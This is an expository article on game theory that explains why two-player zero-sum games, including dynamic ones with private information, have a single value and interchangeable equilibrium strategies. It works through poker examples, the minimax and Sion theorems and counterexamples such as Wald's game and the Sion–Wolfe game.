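# The value and exchangeable equilibrium strategies of zero-sum dynamic games with asymmetric information, and their failure in general-sum games

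## Dynamic games, private information and equilibrium: the terms needed

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each participant's result depends on what the others do. The participants are called players, and a player's payoff is a number that measures how good the outcome is for that player. A zero-sum game has two players, and whatever one gains the other loses, as in two-player poker. A general-sum game has no such restriction, so the players' interests may partly agree, as when two firms would both suffer in a price war.

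Under broad conditions, a two-player zero-sum game has a value, a single number for what one player gains and the other loses when both play well. A player with several equilibrium strategies can also use any of them without knowing which one the opponent has chosen. The simplest proofs concern games in which both players choose once, at the same time, knowing all the payoffs. Most card games are instead dynamic, meaning that they run over several moves, and have asymmetric information, meaning that the players know different things. Much of the theory of dynamic games concerns how far these two properties still hold in such games, and how far they depend on the payoffs summing to zero.

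### A one-card poker game

A small card game called *Stripped-down poker* illustrates most of the terms. It is a worked example for Gambit, a software package that computes equilibria. Alice and Bob each put a dollar in the pot. Alice draws a card, which is a King or a Queen with equal probability, and looks at it without showing Bob. She then either folds, and Bob takes the pot, or bets another dollar. If she bets, Bob can fold and let her take the pot, or call by adding a dollar of his own. If he calls, Alice shows her card and wins the pot with a King or loses it with a Queen. Alice's net payoff is −1 if she folds, +1 if Bob folds, and +2 or −2 if he calls. Bob's payoff is always the negative of Alice's, so the game is zero-sum.

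A pure strategy is a complete plan: it fixes an action for every situation in which the player might have to move. Alice has four of them, because she needs an instruction for each card. Bob has two. Averaging over the two cards gives Alice's expected payoff for each combination:

| Alice's plan | Bob calls | Bob folds |
|---|---|---|
| Bet with either card | 0 | 1 |
| Bet a King, fold a Queen | 1/2 | 0 |
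| Fold a King, bet a Queen | −3/2 | 0 |
| Fold either card | −1 | −1 |

A best reply is a strategy that earns a player as much as possible against a given strategy of the opponent. *Non-Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1951) defines an equilibrium as a list of strategies, one per player, in which each is a best reply to the others. No pair of pure strategies in the table is an equilibrium. If Alice bets with either card, Bob's best reply is to call. If Bob always calls, Alice's best reply is to stop betting her Queens. Bob's best reply is then to fold to every bet, and Alice's best reply to that is to go back to betting with either card.

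The players can escape this circle by randomising. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over pure strategies, and players who use them compare expected payoffs. Nash proved that every finite game (finitely many players, each with finitely many pure strategies) has at least one equilibrium in mixed strategies. In equilibrium in the one-card game, Alice always bets a King and bets a Queen one time in three, and Bob calls two times in three. From the table, each of Alice's first two plans earns her 1/3 against Bob's mixture and the other two earn her −1, so she cannot improve on mixing the first two. If she uses the first plan with probability 1/3 and the second with probability 2/3, she gets 1/3 whether Bob calls or folds, so he cannot improve either, and the game is worth a third of a dollar to Alice.

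### Types, priors and beliefs

Bob knows all the rules, including the deck, the stakes and what Alice may do, but he does not know which card she drew. Game theorists call this imperfect information, because he is missing only the outcome of a past move. A firm that does not know its rival's costs has incomplete information. It seems worse off than Bob, because it cannot work out the rival's payoffs and so does not know which game it is playing.

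For a long time the second kind seemed much harder to handle. Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, attributed this difficulty to an infinite regress. What the first firm should do depends on what it expects the second firm's payoffs to be, but also on what it thinks the second firm expects the first firm's payoffs to be, and so on. Each further level of expectations is a probability distribution over probability distributions.

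Harsanyi solved this by adding a chance move at the start of the game. In his example of two competing firms, one pair of random events fixes each firm's costs and financial resources, and another pair fixes how much each firm finds out about the other. Each firm sees only the events that concern itself, and both know the joint probabilities of all four. A player's type is whatever that player privately knows at the start, and the prior is the distribution from which chance draws the types. Like Bob, each firm now knows the game it is in but has not seen a past move. Nobody has to believe that the chance move really took place. Harsanyi also offered a second interpretation, in which chance draws the players themselves from populations containing a mixture of types.

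The device requires that all the players know the prior and that each player's opinion about the others follow from this prior and the player's own type. Harsanyi called such opinions consistent, and dealt separately with players whose opinions are not. The requirement is harmless with a deck of cards, but less so at a real poker table. In *The Endgame in Poker*, Ferguson and Ferguson study a close relative of the one-card game in which the first player holds a sure winner with a probability $P$ that both players know. They concede that two real opponents would hardly ever arrive at the same $P$ after several rounds of play.

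Their formulas also make it possible to see how much depends on the prior. With antes and bets of one dollar, and as long as $P$ is below 3/4, Alice should bluff with a losing card with probability

$$\frac{1}{3}\cdot\frac{P}{1-P},$$

and the game is worth $\frac{8P}{3}-1$ to her. At $P=1/2$ this gives back the bluffing rate of 1/3 and the value of 1/3. At $P=1/4$ she bluffs one time in nine and loses a third of a dollar on average. Once $P$ reaches 3/4 she can bet every time, Bob does best to fold every time, and she simply collects his ante.

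A belief is the probability that a player assigns to what they have not seen, given what they have. Bob's belief that Alice holds a King starts at the prior, 1/2. In equilibrium Alice draws a King and bets with probability 1/2, and draws a Queen and bets with probability 1/6, so after a bet Bob's belief rises to

$$\frac{1/2}{1/2+1/6}=\frac{3}{4}.$$

At that belief, calling costs Bob one dollar on average, the same as folding, so he is willing to mix. The 3/4 depends on Alice's strategy, not just on the deck. If she bet with every card, Bob's belief would stay at 1/2 after a bet, and if she never bluffed, it would jump to 1. What Bob should believe therefore depends on the strategy he thinks Alice is using, and what Alice should do depends on how Bob will respond, a circularity that a statistician estimating an unknown quantity does not usually face.

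### States, stages, actions and signals

With more rounds of betting, beliefs change more than once. Ferguson and Ferguson also solve a two-round version in which the hidden card stays the same. Suppose the antes are one dollar, each bet equals the pot (two dollars, then six), and Alice holds a winner with probability 1/4. She always bets a winner. With a loser, she bets in the first round with probability 5/12 and, if Bob calls, bets again in the second with probability 2/5. By Bayes's rule, the probability Bob assigns to her holding a winner rises from 1/4 to 4/9 after the first bet and to 2/3 after the second.

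Laraki and Sorin, in *Advances in Zero-Sum Dynamic Games*, give a general description that covers games of this sort and many others. It has four ingredients. The state is a parameter that determines which payoffs apply at the moment. Play proceeds in stages. At each stage the players choose actions, and after it each receives a signal, which is all that this player observes. In order:

1. Chance draws an initial state and sends each player a private signal about it.
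2. Both players choose an action. The two actions $i$ and $j$, together with the state $m$, determine a stage payoff $g(i,j,m)$, which the first player wants to be large and the second small.
3. Chance draws the next state and a new signal for each player, with probabilities that depend on the current state and on both actions. Step 2 then repeats.

A signal may include the opponent's last action, the new state, both, or very little. Players need not see the stage payoffs during play. Theorists mostly combine the stage payoffs $g_1, g_2, \dots$ into one number using either the average over $n$ stages or a discounted sum, $\sum_{r\ge 1}\lambda(1-\lambda)^{r-1}g_r$, which gives earlier stages more weight. A smaller $\lambda$ represents more patient players.

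If the state never changes and all players know it, repeating a zero-sum game does not change the average payoff under optimal play, because the players can use their one-stage optimal strategies independently at each stage. Repetition can matter when the state is hidden or changes over time, and these two cases have separate names.

In a repeated game with incomplete information, chance draws the state once and it stays fixed, but at least one player does not fully know it. The players see each other's actions. For example, Alice might draw a single card and play a hundred hands with it, with no showdown or payment until the end. Acting on what she knows helps her in the current hand but may reveal the card to her opponent for all later hands, so she has to decide how much of her information to use and when.

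In a stochastic game the state changes from stage to stage, and both players always know what it is. Two gamblers whose remaining chips are in plain view are in a similar position. Each hand pays off now and also changes the stacks they bring to the next hand, so an action that is good for this hand may be bad for the next. Since the players have the same information, the difficulty lies in controlling the state. Laraki and Sorin treat stochastic games and games with a fixed, hidden state as special cases of the same model. A state can also be both hidden and changing, in which case the players face both difficulties.

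### Behaviour strategies and perfect recall

The number of complete plans, or pure strategies, grows quickly even in small games. In *A Simplified Two-Person Poker*, Kuhn analysed a game with three cards, numbered 1 to 3, in which each player is privately dealt one. Each player antes one unit and may then bet one more. The higher card wins unless a player passes when facing a bet. Even in this game, the first player has 27 pure strategies and the second has 64. Kuhn discarded the plans that could not help a player and described the remaining play with five probabilities, such as how often the first player opens with a bet when holding the 1.

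A description of this kind is called a behaviour strategy. It gives a probability for each action, for each thing a player may know when moving. In the general model, what a player knows at a given stage is a private history, the sequence of that player's own signals and actions so far. Foo and Schipper (2025), in *Kuhn's Theorem for Games of the Extensive Form with Unawareness*, distinguish behaviour strategies from mixed strategies by when the player randomises. A player using a mixed strategy randomises once over complete plans before play begins, while a player using a behaviour strategy randomises separately at each information set, meaning a set of positions that the player cannot tell apart. In the one-card game, Alice has two information sets and Bob has one. If Alice uses the mixed strategy that chooses "bet with either card" with probability 1/3 and "bet a King, fold a Queen" with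 probability 2/3, she produces the same play as with the behaviour strategy of always betting a King and betting a Queen with probability 1/3.

This agreement depends on perfect recall, the condition that a player never forgets what they once knew or did. One person at a card table normally satisfies it, but a team that counts as one player may not. Suppose that "Alice" in the two-round game is a pair of partners. One sees the card and decides on the first bet, and the other decides on the second bet without having seen the card. As a single player, Alice has forgotten her card by the second round. Kuhn's theorem states that, under perfect recall, every mixed strategy has an equivalent behaviour strategy.

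### Two properties and three questions

Kuhn's three-card game has many equilibria. The second player has only one optimal behaviour strategy, which is to bet the 1 a third of the time after a pass and call with the 2 a third of the time after a bet. The first player has a family of optimal strategies, one for each probability $\gamma$ of opening with a bet on the 3. In each, they open with a bet on the 1 with probability $\gamma/3$ and call with the 2 with probability $\gamma/3+1/3$. Their bluffing therefore ranges from never, at $\gamma=0$, to a third of their 1s, at $\gamma=1$. Each of these strategies forms an equilibrium with the second player's strategy, and in every such equilibrium the first player loses an average of 1/18 of a unit per hand.

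The game has two properties that all two-player zero-sum games share. Every equilibrium of any one such game gives the first player the same payoff. And if such a game has two equilibria, the first player's strategy from one forms an equilibrium with the second player's strategy from the other.

Whether an equilibrium exists, whether all equilibria give each player the same payoff, and whether their strategies can be exchanged are three separate questions. Nash's theorem guarantees an equilibrium in every finite game, zero-sum or not, but it doesn't answer the other two questions. Outside zero-sum games, an answer to one of those two doesn't settle the other. In one of Nash's examples, equilibrium strategies can be exchanged, but the payoffs differ between equilibria. Each player's choice determines only whether the opponent gets 1 or 0, so no player can gain by changing their own strategy.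 Every pair of strategies is therefore an equilibrium, and equilibrium payoffs range from 0 to 1.

Equilibria can also give the same payoffs without being exchangeable. Suppose the first player chooses top or bottom and the second chooses left or right. Both get 1 at top-left and at bottom-right. Only the first player gets 1 at top-right, and only the second does at bottom-left; the other player gets 0. The only equilibria are top-left and bottom-right, which give the same payoffs. But if the first player plays top from the first equilibrium and the second plays right from the second, the result is not an equilibrium, because the second player gets 0 and would get 1 by switching to left.

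## Why a two-player zero-sum game has one value and exchangeable equilibrium strategies

The single equilibrium payoff and the exchangeability of equilibrium strategies both follow from a chain of four inequalities. Let $x$ be a strategy of the first player, $y$ a strategy of the second, and $u(x,y)$ the amount that the first player expects to receive from the second. The first player is the maximiser of $u$, and the second is the minimiser. Strategies can be pure or mixed, as long as each pair determines one number $u(x,y)$.

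### Lower and upper value

If the maximiser commits to $x$, the minimiser can push the payoff down to the smallest value of $u(x,y)$ over all $y$, and no further. That number is what $x$ guarantees. In the same way, each strategy $y$ puts a ceiling on the payoff, the largest value of $u(x,y)$ over all $x$. The lower value is the best guarantee, and the upper value is the lowest ceiling:

$$\underline v=\sup_x\inf_y u(x,y),\qquad \overline v=\inf_y\sup_x u(x,y).$$

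Sup and inf stand for maximum and minimum, except that no strategy has to reach them. Aspect and Ewerhart (2026), in *Finite Approximations of the Sion–Wolfe Game*, interpret the lower and upper values as the results of moving in turn. For the lower value, the maximiser moves first, and the minimiser sees the chosen mixed strategy (but not the outcome of the randomisation) before replying. For the upper value, the order is reversed.

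The lower value never exceeds the upper value. For any $x$ and $y$, the guarantee of $x$ is at most $u(x,y)$, and the ceiling of $y$ is at least $u(x,y)$, so the best guarantee is at most the lowest ceiling. When the lower and upper values are equal, their common value is the value of the game.

The most Alice can guarantee herself and the lowest ceiling Bob can impose on her payoff need not be equal. In the one-card poker game, if both players have to use pure strategies, her best guarantee is 0 and his lowest ceiling is 1/2, which he achieves by always calling. Mixed strategies raise her guarantee to 1/3 and lower his ceiling to 1/3.

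### The chain of inequalities

Suppose that $(x,y)$ and $(x',y')$ are both equilibria. Then

$$u(x,y)\;\ge\;u(x',y)\;\ge\;u(x',y')\;\ge\;u(x,y')\;\ge\;u(x,y).$$

1. In the equilibrium $(x,y)$, the maximiser cannot gain by switching from $x$ to $x'$.
2. In the equilibrium $(x',y')$, the minimiser cannot gain by switching from $y'$ to $y$. **This step uses opposed interests:** equilibrium only implies that the minimiser's own payoff would not rise, and because that payoff is $-u$, it follows that $u$ would not fall.
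3. In the equilibrium $(x',y')$, the maximiser cannot gain by switching from $x'$ to $x$.
4. In the equilibrium $(x,y)$, the minimiser cannot gain by switching from $y$ to $y'$. **This step uses opposed interests** in the same way as step 2.

The chain starts and ends with the same number, so all four payoffs are equal. In particular $u(x,y)=u(x',y')$, which is the first property.

For the second, take the recombined pair $(x,y')$. The maximiser can get at most $u(x',y')$ against $y'$, because $x'$ is a best reply to $y'$, and $x$ achieves this payoff. The minimiser cannot get the payoff below $u(x,y)$ against $x$, and $y'$ achieves this minimum. Neither player can gain by switching, so $(x,y')$ is an equilibrium, and the same argument works for $(x',y)$. Game theorists call such equilibria interchangeable.

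Steps 1 and 3 hold in any two-player game. Steps 2 and 4 can fail when the payoffs do not sum to zero, because a switch that doesn't help the second player might still hurt the first. *Strictly Competitive Games* derives the first property from a condition weaker than zero-sum payoffs, that whatever is better for one player is worse for the other. Steps 2 and 4 need only this condition, so the second property follows too. If the players mix, the condition must also hold for expected payoffs.

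The argument compares only the payoffs of whole strategies, so it does not depend on how many strategies there are, whether the players can mix them, or what either player knows. Private information makes the strategies more complicated but does not change the argument.

The argument also works for approximate equilibria. In an $\varepsilon$-equilibrium, neither player can gain more than $\varepsilon$ by switching, so each inequality in the chain can be off by at most $\varepsilon$. Two inequalities connect $u(x,y)$ with $u(x',y')$, so the payoffs of two $\varepsilon$-equilibria differ by at most $2\varepsilon$. A similar count shows that recombining their strategies gives a $4\varepsilon$-equilibrium. This matters in infinite games, where exact equilibria may not exist.

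### Equilibria are the pairs of optimal strategies

An optimal strategy guarantees its player the value against every opposing strategy. In a zero-sum game with a value, the equilibria are exactly the pairs of optimal strategies.

Suppose first that $(x,y)$ is an equilibrium. The minimiser has no better reply to $x$ than $y$, so $x$ guarantees a payoff of at least $u(x,y)$, and the lower value is at least $u(x,y)$. The maximiser has no better reply to $y$ than $x$, so $y$ keeps the payoff to at most $u(x,y)$, and the upper value is at most $u(x,y)$. Since the lower value cannot exceed the upper value, both equal $u(x,y)$, and both strategies are optimal.

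Conversely, suppose that the game has a value $v$ and that $x$ and $y$ are optimal. Then $x$ guarantees a payoff of at least $v$ against every strategy of the minimiser, and $y$ keeps the payoff to at most $v$ against every strategy of the maximiser. Hence $u(x,y) = v$, and neither player can do better by deviating alone, so the pair is an equilibrium.

The set of equilibria is therefore the product of the two players' sets of optimal strategies, so any optimal strategy of one player forms an equilibrium with any optimal strategy of the other. Nash proved that the equilibria form a product in every game where they are interchangeable, and he called such games solvable. In a finite zero-sum game, each player's set of optimal strategies is also convex, meaning that any mixture of two optimal strategies is optimal. Raghavan adds in *Zero-Sum Two-Person Games* that this set has finitely many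 corners, which can be listed using a theorem of Shapley and Snow. In Kuhn's three-card game, the first player's optimal strategies form a line segment from $\gamma=0$ to $\gamma=1$, and the second player has only one optimal strategy.

A small matrix shows how many equilibria can share one value. The maximiser chooses a row and the minimiser a column.

| | Left | Middle | Right | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
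| Top | 2 | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| Centre | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Bottom | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| **Ceiling** | 2 | 2 | 5 | |

The maximiser can guarantee at least 2 and the minimiser can hold the payoff to at most 2, so the value of the game is 2. Top and centre are each optimal for the maximiser, and left and middle are each optimal for the minimiser, which gives four pure equilibria. Any mixture of top and centre is also optimal, as is any mixture of left and middle, so there are infinitely many equilibria, all with payoff 2. No equilibrium uses bottom, because giving it any probability would bring the payoff against left below 2.

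Optimal strategies can still earn different amounts against an opponent who makes mistakes. If the minimiser plays the right column, top earns 5 and centre only 4. A pair of strategies can also yield the value without being an equilibrium. In the one-card game, if Alice bets with either card while Bob calls two times in three, she gets 1/3, which is the value. But always betting guarantees her only 0, which is what she gets if Bob always calls. Her strategy is a best reply to an optimal strategy but is not itself optimal. The exchange property covers only strategies that belong to some equilibrium.

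### The minimax theorem

None of this proves that an equilibrium exists. Raghavan's handbook chapter gives an example of a game with no equilibrium in pure strategies. The first player picks a card numbered 1, 2 or 3, and the second tries to guess it, hearing "high" or "low" after each wrong guess. The second player pays the first one unit per guess. With pure strategies, the first player can guarantee receiving only 1, since the second might guess right at once. The second player can limit the payment to 2 by guessing the middle card first.

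Mixed strategies close the gap. The first player picks cards 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 2/5, 1/5 and 2/5, which guarantees an average of at least 9/5. The second player starts with card 2 with probability 3/5, and with card 1 or card 3 with probability 1/5 each. If a first guess of 1 or 3 is wrong, the second player tries the other of those two cards before card 2. This strategy keeps the average at or below 9/5.

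Von Neumann proved in 1928 that mixing always closes the gap in finite games. His minimax theorem states that for every matrix of payoffs $a_{ij}$ there are mixed strategies $x^*$ and $y^*$ and a number $v$ such that

$$\sum_i x_i^*a_{ij}\ge v\ \text{ for every column } j,\qquad \sum_j a_{ij}y_j^*\le v\ \text{ for every row } i.$$

The proof below uses the fact that a flat boundary (a line in the plane, a hyperplane in higher dimensions) can separate two convex sets that do not meet. Fix any number $c$. Each mixed strategy of the minimiser gives a list of payoffs, one for each row, which we can treat as the coordinates of a point. These points form a convex set $K$. Let $Q$ be the set of points whose coordinates are all below $c$. There are two cases, depending on whether $K$ and $Q$ meet.

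- **$K$ and $Q$ meet.** The minimiser then has a mixed strategy that holds every row below $c$, so the upper value is below $c$.
- **$K$ and $Q$ do not meet.** A hyperplane then separates them, which means that there are weights, one per row and not all zero, whose weighted sum is at least as large at every point of $K$ as at any point of $Q$. No weight can be negative, because points of $Q$ can have coordinates as low as one likes, and a negative weight would turn these into arbitrarily large sums. After rescaling so that they add up to 1, the weights form a mixed strategy of the maximiser. Since $Q$ contains points as close as one likes to $(c,\dots,c)$, this strategy earns at least $c$ against everything, and the lower value is at least $c$.

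If the lower value were less than the upper value, neither case would hold for a number $c$ strictly between them. The two values are therefore equal. Optimal strategies exist because the mixed strategies form a closed and bounded set, and a continuous function on such a set reaches its maximum and minimum.

In the one-card game, this construction recovers the solution from the previous section. Alice has only two useful plans, betting with either card and betting only with a King. They earn her 0 and 1/2 respectively if Bob always calls, and 1 and 0 if he always folds, so $K$ is the segment from $(0,\tfrac12)$ to $(1,0)$. As $c$ rises from 0, the corner of $Q$ moves up the diagonal until it touches this segment at $(\tfrac13,\tfrac13)$, where Bob calls with probability 2/3. The separating line is $z_1+2z_2=1$. Scaling its weights to sum to 1 gives Alice's optimal mixture, which plays the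 first plan with probability 1/3 and the second with probability 2/3.

According to Simons, in *Minimax Theorems and Their Proofs*, Ville gave the first elementary proof of the minimax theorem in 1938, also starting from an either-or theorem about matrices. The theorem can also be proved by linear programming, which maximises or minimises a linear quantity subject to linear inequalities. In *Zero-Sum Games and Linear Programming Duality*, von Stengel (2022) writes the maximiser's problem as finding the mixed strategy with the highest guarantee and the minimiser's as finding the one with the lowest ceiling. Each problem is the other's dual. The duality theorem for linear programs states that if the constraints of both problems can be satisfied, both have optimal solutions, and these give the same number. The constraints can be satisfied here because any mixed strategy meets them if the guarantee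 is low enough or the ceiling high enough, so the minimax theorem follows. Standard software for linear programs can therefore compute optimal strategies.

The minimax theorem follows from the duality theorem, but von Stengel points out that Dantzig's classic derivation of duality from minimax is incomplete, because it needs an assumption strong enough to prove duality on its own. Many authors nevertheless treat the two theorems as equivalent.

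Nash's existence theorem gives a third proof of the minimax theorem, since an equilibrium of a zero-sum game is a pair of optimal strategies. Nash (1950), in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games*, noted that for these games the existence of an equilibrium is equivalent to the minimax theorem. *Formalizing Scarf, Brouwer, and Nash in Lean* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof of Nash's theorem.

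### What Sion's theorem weakens

Von Neumann's theorem uses two features of finite games. Expected payoff is linear in each player's mixed strategy, and each set of mixed strategies is convex and compact. In a compact set, a sequence of strategies cannot drift off without coming close, again and again, to some strategy in the set. Sion (1958), in *On General Minimax Theorems*, proved that the lower and upper values are equal under weaker conditions:

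- **Convexity instead of linearity.** Both strategy sets are convex. For each $y$ and each number $c$, the strategies $x$ that earn at least $c$ form a convex set, and for each $x$, so do the strategies $y$ that concede at most $c$.
- **Semicontinuity instead of continuity.** The payoff may jump, but only in one direction for each player. If the maximiser's strategies approach a limit, the limit does at least as well against any fixed $y$ as the strategies leading up to it. The same holds for the minimiser.
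- **Compactness on one side only.** One of the two strategy sets must be compact.

Sion combined earlier theorems that had relaxed either linearity or continuity. He also showed by example that semicontinuity cannot be dropped. In his example, each player chooses a number from 0 to 1, without mixing. The maximiser gets 0 if the minimiser chooses 0 and the maximiser's number is below 1/2, or if the minimiser chooses 1 and the maximiser's number is 1/2 or more. In all other cases the maximiser gets 1. The minimiser can answer any number with 0 or 1 and hold the maximiser to 0, so the lower value is 0. The maximiser can also answer any number with one that gets 1, so the upper value is 1.

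Only one point violates Sion's conditions. When the minimiser plays 1, the maximiser wins with every number below 1/2 but not with 1/2. If the maximiser also won with 1/2 in that case, playing 1/2 would win against every choice the minimiser could make, and the value would be 1.

When players with infinitely many pure strategies can mix them, expected payoff is again linear in each player's mixed strategy, so the convexity conditions hold. Compactness and semicontinuity can still fail, and for each failure there is a well-known example of a game that has no value.

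### Naming the larger integer

In a game that Wald published in 1945, two players each name a positive integer, and the one with the larger number wins 1 from the other. Equal numbers give a draw. For any mixed strategy of the maximiser and any $\varepsilon > 0$, there is an integer $N$ such that the maximiser names $N$ or more with probability less than $\varepsilon$. The minimiser can name $N$ and keep the expected payoff below $-1+2\varepsilon$. The lower value is therefore −1, and by symmetry the upper value is +1.

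The payoffs are between −1 and 1, so the gap is as wide as possible. Compactness fails here because a player can keep moving probability to larger and larger integers without approaching any mixed strategy. If one player had an upper limit, such as 100, and the other had none, the other could always win by naming 101, and the game would have a value.

A bounded game can also have a value but no equilibrium. If the maximiser names a positive integer $n$ and receives $1-1/n$ whatever the minimiser does, the value is 1, but no strategy guarantees it. For infinite games, *The minimax property in infinite two-person win-lose games* (2023) therefore requires only that each player can guarantee the value to within any positive error.

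### The Sion–Wolfe game

Sion and Wolfe published a game in 1957 in which each player chooses a number between 0 and 1. These choices form a compact set, but the payoff has jumps. The game describes a battle on two fields. Each player divides one unit of force between them, and the second player already has an extra half unit on the second field. The first player sends $x$ to the first field, the second sends $y$, and the larger force wins each field. After adding a constant, the first player's payoff is

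$$K(x,y)=\begin{cases}-1 & \text{if } x<y<x+\tfrac12,\\ 0 & \text{if } y=x \text{ or } y=x+\tfrac12,\\ +1 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The lower value is 1/3. The maximiser can guarantee it by choosing 0 with probability 1/3 and 1 with probability 2/3. No mixed strategy guarantees more. If a strategy gives numbers below 1/2 a total probability of at most 1/3, the minimiser can reply with 1. The maximiser wins against 1 only with numbers below 1/2, so the payoff is at most 1/3. If the strategy gives those numbers more than 1/3, the minimiser can choose a $y$ slightly below 1/2 such that the numbers below $y$ still have total probability above 1/3. The maximiser loses with every number below $y$, so the payoff is less than $\tfrac23-\tfrac13=\tfrac13$.

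The upper value is 3/7. The minimiser can impose this ceiling by choosing 1/4, 1/2 and 1 with probabilities 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7. The maximiser has a reply worth at least 3/7 to any mixed strategy:

- If the minimiser chooses 1 with probability at most 4/7, the maximiser replies with 1, which beats every smaller number.
- If the minimiser chooses 1 more often than that, and numbers strictly between 0 and 1/2 with probability at most 1/7, the maximiser replies with 0. This wins with probability at least 4/7 and loses with probability at most 1/7.
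- In the remaining case, the maximiser replies with a number slightly below 1/2, which still has more than 1/7 of the probability below it. It beats those smaller numbers and also beats 1, so it wins with probability above 5/7.

The player who moves second can thus always choose a number below 1/2 but close enough to it to beat what the first has placed just below 1/2. This advantage is worth up to $\tfrac37-\tfrac13=\tfrac2{21}$. The payoff in an $\varepsilon$-equilibrium must be at least the upper value minus $\varepsilon$ and at most the lower value plus $\varepsilon$, so the game has no $\varepsilon$-equilibrium for $\varepsilon$ below 1/21.

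Boudreau and Schwartz (2019), in *A Knife-Point Case for Sion and Wolfe's Game*, showed that the game has a value if the payoff is changed at a single point, so that the maximiser gets 0 instead of 1 when $x=1$ and $y=0$. It is then an equilibrium for both players to choose 0, 1/2 and 1 with equal probability, and the value is 1/3. The changed payoff still violates semicontinuity, so Sion's conditions are sufficient but not necessary for a value to exist.

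Replacing the interval with a fine grid of points doesn't determine a value for the original game. Every such finite game has a value, but Aspect and Ewerhart found that it depends on the grid. If the grid divides the interval into an even number of steps (at least four), the value is 2/5. With an odd number (at least five), 1/2 is not on the grid and the ties at $y=x+\tfrac12$ disappear, which makes the value 3/7. Restoring these ties in slightly different ways gives 2/5, 1/3 or 1/2, the last of which is above the upper value of the original game.

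### Strategy pairs without a definite payoff

Khan, Pedersen and Stinchcombe (2026) show in *All Games Have Equilibria* that both games have equilibria when players can use finitely additive mixed strategies. Such a strategy can give every integer probability zero and still have a total probability of 1, so that the player names a number "larger than any given integer". In the Sion–Wolfe game, a player can similarly choose a number "just below 1/2".

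With these strategies, equilibria of the same zero-sum game can have different payoffs. In the integer game, every number from −1 to 1 is an equilibrium payoff. In the Sion–Wolfe game, there is an equilibrium with payoff 2/5 if both players can get equally close to 1/2, and one with payoff 1/3 if the minimiser can get closer. Khan and colleagues conclude that it is a mistake to assume a zero-sum game must have just one value.

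This does not contradict the chain of inequalities, because the chain assumes that a pair of strategies determines a single payoff, which is no longer true. Suppose both players in the integer game use such strategies. For any fixed number chosen by the minimiser, the maximiser's number is larger with probability 1, so averaging over the maximiser's choice first gives +1. Averaging over the minimiser's choice first gives −1. Steps 1 and 2 of the chain require the same value of $u(x',y)$, but here the value may differ between them.

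If the order of averaging is fixed, each pair of strategies again has a single payoff. *Solution of Wald's game using loadings and allowed strategies* (2011) reports an earlier result that the integer game then has a value, but that this value favours the player whose choice comes first in the averaging. The rules of the game treat the two players alike, so this advantage comes entirely from the method of calculation.

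## Why private information and many stages leave the value in place

The integer game and the Sion–Wolfe game have no value because the players can choose among infinitely many actions. In a card game with a fixed number of moves, each player has only finitely many complete plans, no matter how much the players hide from each other. We can therefore write the game as a matrix, with a row for each of the maximiser's plans and a column for each of the minimiser's, and apply von Neumann's theorem. We must still check that players who randomise move by move can do as well as players who pick a whole plan at random before play.

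### A one-stage game with a hidden state

Chance picks state A or state B with equal probability. Alice sees the state and chooses a row, while Bob chooses a column without seeing it. Bob pays Alice the amount shown:

| | State A: left | State A: right | State B: left | State B: right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A plan for Alice names a row for each state, so she has four plans. Bob has two. Averaging over the two states gives the matrix:

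| Alice's plan | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top in both states | 1/2 | 0 |
| Top in A, bottom in B | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Bottom in A, top in B | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom in both states | 0 | 1/2 |

The second plan guarantees Alice a payoff of 1/2, and she can't get more than 1/2 in either column, so the value is 1/2. If Alice could not see the state, she would have only the first and last plans, and the value would be 1/4. If Bob could see the state too, he would choose right in A and left in B, and Alice would get 0.

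Private information affects the matrix only through the averaging, which requires a common prior. Suppose Alice thinks the two states are equally likely, but Bob thinks state A has probability 9/10. If she uses her second plan and he plays left, she expects to receive 1/2 and he expects to pay 9/10. Their expected payoffs no longer sum to zero, even though their actual payoffs always do, so the chain of inequalities doesn't apply.

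### The value does not fix what each type receives

Alice has only one optimal strategy, because putting any probability on another plan lowers her payoff against left or against right. If Bob plays left with probability $q$, Alice gets $q$ in state A and $1-q$ in state B, which averages to 1/2 for every $q$. All his mixtures are therefore optimal, and each forms an equilibrium with Alice's plan.

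These equilibria are interchangeable and have the same expected payoff, but Alice's payoff when she has seen state A can be anything from 0 to 1, depending on which equilibrium Bob plays. The uniqueness result concerns the expected payoff before chance draws the state. Once Alice knows that the state is A, she would prefer the equilibrium with $q=1$, but she can do nothing to bring it about.

The prior determines whether this happens. Let $p$ be the probability of state A. Each $q$ gives Alice an expected payoff of $pq+(1-p)(1-q)$, which is a straight line when plotted against $p$. Bob chooses the lowest line, so the value is

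$$v(p)=\min_{0\le q\le 1}\,[\,pq+(1-p)(1-q)\,]=\min(p,\,1-p).$$

At $p=1/2$ all the lines cross at height 1/2, so each of the corresponding strategies is optimal for Bob. At $p=0.6$ his only optimal strategy is to play right, so Alice gets 0 in state A and 1 in state B, and the value is 0.4. The payoffs by type are ambiguous only where the graph of the value has a corner.

*Structure in the Value Function of Two-Player Zero-Sum Games of Incomplete Information* (Wiggers, Oliehoek and Roijers, 2016) proves a general version of this formula. When the beliefs of each maximiser type about the minimiser's type are held fixed, each minimiser strategy gives one payoff for each type of the maximiser. The average of these payoffs is linear in the prior over the maximiser's types, and the value is the minimum of these averages over the minimiser's strategies. The value is therefore concave in that prior.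 By the same argument with the players swapped, it is convex in the prior over the minimiser's types.

### Adding a second stage

Alice and Bob now play twice in the same state. After the first stage, each sees what the other did, but Bob does not see the payoff until the end. The final payoff is the average of the two stages' payoffs.

The matrix is already large. Alice may have to move in 10 situations, with two at the first stage (one per state) and eight at the second (one for each state and each pair of first-stage actions). With two actions in each, she has $2^{10}=1{,}024$ plans. Bob may have to move in five situations, so he has 32 plans. With a third stage, Bob would have about two million plans and Alice more than four trillion. We can, however, solve the two-stage game without writing out its matrix.

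If Alice begins with her one-stage optimal strategy, playing top in state A and bottom in state B, she earns 1/2 at the first stage. But her action reveals the state to Bob, so she earns nothing at the second stage and averages only 1/4.

Suppose instead that Alice ignores the state at the first stage and plays top or bottom with equal probability. Whichever column Bob picks, he pays 1 only if the state and Alice's row both match it, so her expected payoff is 1/4. Bob learns nothing about the state from her move, so at the second stage she can play top in A and bottom in B for an expected payoff of 1/2. Her total is 3/4, or 3/8 per stage.

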